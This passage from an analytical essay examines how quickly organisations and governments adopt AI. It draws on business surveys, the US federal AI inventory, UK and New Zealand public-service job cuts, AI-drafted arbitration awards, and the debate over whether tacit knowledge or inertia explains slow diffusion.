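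AI use is also often shallow. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully built AI into their main operations. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of US firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a few.

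AI use has grown faster than its effect on profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had increased their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year before. People may overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. They may also save time that their employer cannot turn into profit. If AI cuts an hour from each caseworker's day but claims still wait three weeks for a doctor's report, the office will pay the same wages and settle the same number of claims.

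Managers have predicted their use of AI better than its effect on jobs. According to TechInformed's (2026) account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but only 14% of those surveyed in 2026 said it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction. That forecast may also prove too high, although the AI systems respondents use have improved.

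### What governments count

The US government publishes an inventory of its agencies' uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before. But ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the earlier total as roughly 2,133, which would make the increase 69%. NASA accounts for a good part of the growth on either count. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses, a rise of about 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the overall increase probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's additions.

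An inventory of this kind is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a tool that three scientists use and a system that screens a million applications each count as one entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office that compiles the inventory, also lets agencies certify their uses of common commercial software as a group instead of listing each one. FedScoop reports that most listed uses are still pilots or have not begun.

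The most relevant entries are those that agencies must label "high-impact", which roughly means that AI output is a main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. OMB requires agencies to list these individually. But the total does not show how many decisions AI makes, because a person may still make the final decision and FedScoop found that agencies differed widely in how they disclosed such uses.

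The British trial with 20,000 civil servants measured access and the participants' own estimates of the time they saved, which averaged 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for the same assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in late 2024. Its evaluators asked staff about the time they saved and also observed some of them at work. Staff with Copilot made slides faster but to a lower standard, and they took longer to analyse spreadsheets and made more mistakes. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though they had collected little data on this.

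In November 2025 the same department was planning to shrink from 8,000 posts to 6,500 (Dunton, 2025, *DBT's plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed 'irrational'*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, also records the planned cuts. A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2025), that reductions in the teams that help exporters would continue through 2026. By July 2026 a civil-service union, the FDA, was criticising an "AI-enabled" restructure at the department. In *Technology cannot replace trust*, its representative Newman (2026) wrote that members saw real uses for AI, but he distinguished using technology to improve work from using it as a justification.

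The time savings from the larger trial are too small to explain cuts of this size. If all 8,000 staff saved 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and managers could put every minute to use, the department would save the working time of about 460 people, less than a third of the 1,500 posts. It would have to find the rest by doing less, reorganising, or using AI that does much more than this assistant. The department also planned the cuts during a squeeze on spending, so it may have turned to AI to cope with cuts it would have made anyway.

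It will be difficult to check which of these happened. In July 2026 the government broke up its science and technology department and shared out the work, and the official *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Comparing staff numbers before and after the restructure will mean separating jobs that disappeared from jobs that moved.

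### New Zealand's plan

New Zealand's government has announced far larger cuts and linked them openly to AI. In May 2026 its finance minister, Nicola Willis, said it would cut about 8,700 public-service jobs by the middle of 2029, leaving 55,000, and require agencies to adopt AI faster. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026) puts the reduction at 14% and the expected savings at NZ$2.4 billion. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their own firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, a twentieth of the cut New Zealand planned over about the same period.

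AI would not have to make up for all of it. The plan also includes three years of budget cuts for most agencies and a large reduction in the number of departments, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Willis argued that New Zealand had 39 departments and ministries while Australia had 16, and that much of the government's back office still looked like "an eighties relic" (1News, *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced*, 2026). Merging two payroll offices saves money with or without AI. If services get worse, it will be hard to tell how much of the harm came from AI, from the mergers or from having fewer people.

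Public-administration researchers Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026) think it far from certain that fewer staff and more AI will give taxpayers better value (*The push for a smaller public service risks coming at a larger cost*). Sinclair (2026) goes further, predicting from other countries' experience that replacing staff with AI will create more problems than it solves (*Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*). That prediction needs evidence about the particular systems New Zealand buys. The Robodebt case showed that a government can cause enormous harm through automation without losing any tacit knowledge.

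New Zealand's social security law also allows automated systems to make some welfare decisions, so the government can legally replace human decision-makers in at least one area. But the law doesn't show how many decisions are automated or how many caseworkers' jobs are affected. An automated system might raise everyone's pension by the rate of inflation, which takes no judgment, or it might stop a payment because a claimant's explanation seemed unconvincing. Measuring what the law has changed would require separate counts of these two kinds of decision, and of how many were overturned on appeal.

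The plan's future became less certain after the election in November 2026. The governing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats in parliament, one short of a majority, according to WAM's *New Zealand election results show no parliamentary majority* (2026). Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, will need the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. Willis lost her seat. But The Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026) quotes experts who thought a new government under Luxon might cut the public service further. The 8,700 is therefore still a planned figure and should be counted separately from posts already cut.

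### Awards, judgments and payment orders

AI has come closest to writing a binding decision in arbitration, where parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both parties have to choose it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in arbitral institutions*, the system summarises each side's submissions and the parties check the summaries. The system then analyses the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues.

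The system therefore completes most of the task while a person keeps the authority to decide. *The AI Arbitrator*, by another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, describes this as a supervised workflow rather than a robot judge. The value of this supervision depends on what the arbitrator reads. AAA-ICDR reports that early tests reached a result 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. If the arbitrator saved that time because she no longer had to type up the history of the dispute, she may be judging as carefully as before. If she saved it by reading the summary instead of the contract, she will miss anything the system left out unless one of the parties notices it.

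The parties' check is a sensible safeguard, because each knows its own case and has a reason to complain about a bad summary. A benefits office could copy it by showing claimants the system's summary of their case before anyone makes a decision. The AI arbitrator started with an easy kind of dispute, one decided without a hearing. A human arbitrator in such a case has no witness to watch or tone of voice to interpret, so she has almost no information that the system lacks. AAA-ICDR, which built the system with McKinsey's AI division, planned to add other industries and larger claims during 2026. Disputes that depend on whether a witness is honest would be a harder test of the argument from tacit knowledge.

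AI can enter a court's rulings without the court having decided to adopt it. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern in one court and a law clerk in the other had used AI while preparing the drafts, which were issued before the usual checks. Bonney and colleagues likewise found that workers in some firms use AI although the firm reports no use. A court's official policy may therefore be a poor guide to how its rulings are written.

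Courts can also automate decisions without advanced AI. In Germany, a creditor can apply for a payment order, which courts process largely by computer without checking whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects, the case can go to an ordinary court, where a judge considers it. The procedure works without a judge's knowledge because it relies on the debtor to object when the claim is wrong. This saves a great deal of time on undisputed debts, but someone who does not open her post can be ordered to pay money she does not owe. Automating these orders is a form of substitution, but it is not evidence that a machine has acquired a judge's tacit knowledge, because issuing them does not require that knowledge.

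### Why organisations may change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important work, however quickly the models improve. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of better models, the development of useful products, people's first use of those products, and *diffusion*, in which organisations and laws change to take full advantage of them. They think diffusion takes decades because people and organisations can adapt only so fast.

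The main historical example is electricity. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, so they gained little. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work, and changed how they trained and managed people, which took about forty years. A better motor would not have helped much in the meantime, because the factory's layout limited the gains.

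McKinsey's survey fits this account quite well. Nearly three quarters of the organisations that had gained most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. One of the survey's authors concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". But the group that gained most contains only 92 respondents, and the cause may run the other way, since a company that finds AI profitable has more reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells advice on reorganising companies.

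The main evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is how fast firms are adopting AI. The share of US firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by late 2029. The share of large organisations using agents beyond pilots rose by 13 points in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these figures measure use, which they expect to spread faster than organisations change. So far, two findings support them: the share of organisations with higher profits has stayed flat, and few firms have cut jobs. Their forecast would be much weaker if, after a few more years of wide use, the number of whole tasks and decisions that organisations hand over to AI were growing rapidly.

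AI could also speed up the reorganisation itself, which an electric motor could not do. An agent might trace every form through a benefits office, find that claims wait three weeks for a doctor's report, and propose a different order of work. Someone with authority would still have to approve the change, and the doctors would have to agree to it. But the ministry might finish in a month what used to take a team of consultants a year. If organisations start to use agents this way, the forty years that electricity took will be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

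Narayanan and Kapoor's limit applies to how fast an organisation can learn to use a technology well. A minister can order its use, or remove staff, much faster, so slow diffusion does not protect people from hasty government decisions. The Australian department rolled out Robodebt faster than it could train staff to answer enquiries. If New Zealand removes posts on schedule while its agencies adapt at the pace of the factories, the work will fall on the remaining staff or go undone.

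### Knowledge limits or inertia

People who think tacit knowledge limits AI can attribute slow adoption to managers trying to hand over decisions and finding that the systems lack something. Those who think old arrangements survive through habit and self-interest can say that managers have hardly tried. The average adoption rate across all firms cannot show which is right, because it would be low under either explanation.

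Firms mostly report ordinary obstacles to using AI. The OECD report lists trouble paying for it, a lack of specialised skills, uncertainty about the law, and difficulty fitting AI into existing systems, all of which can delay a useful technology for years. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said the cost of running AI had limited its use. These answers suggest, but only weakly, that inertia and expense explain the delay better than tacit knowledge does. A manager can't report a hidden function she has never noticed, and "difficulty fitting AI into existing systems" could describe either an old database or a safeguard like the benefits office's separate tray for hostel residents.

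Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms, which both the inertia and tacit-knowledge explanations predict. Young firms have no old habits to overcome. They also have less unwritten knowledge to lose, because their staff have not had time to develop routines that nobody remembers the reason for. A comparison of young and old firms would separate the two explanations only if it also measured how well the firms did the same work. If young firms with AI serve customers as well as old firms do, the old firms' unwritten knowledge probably adds little to that work.

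Looking at which decisions institutions stop short of automating would be more informative than looking at how fast AI spreads. Suppose a ministry gives ten benefits offices the same system, enough money, proper training and legal permission to automate any decision. If tacit knowledge is the limit, the offices should automate routine claims quickly, then stop at roughly the same difficult claims, where auditors keep finding mistakes. If inertia is the limit, where each office stops should depend on who manages it, and the offices that automate the most should make no more mistakes than the rest.

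Rapid adoption shows that managers are willing to use AI, and sometimes to replace people with it, but not that the replacement works. Some managers adopt a technology because their competitors have, so the 41% of large American firms that use AI may not each have decided independently that it is worth using. In the Census survey, firms that use AI more widely also tend to perform better, which is some evidence that AI helps them, but successful firms can also afford more experiments.

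New Zealand could learn from its plan whether AI can replace officials, as well as whether the plan saved NZ$2.4 billion. Before removing a post, a department could record the post's tasks and whether an AI system, a colleague or nobody will do them afterwards. A year later, auditors could check a sample of those tasks. If a system was doing most of them well, the cut would be evidence that AI can replace that kind of official. If nobody was doing them and nobody had complained, the post may not have been needed, but auditors should also ask the people least likely to complain whether they were affected.
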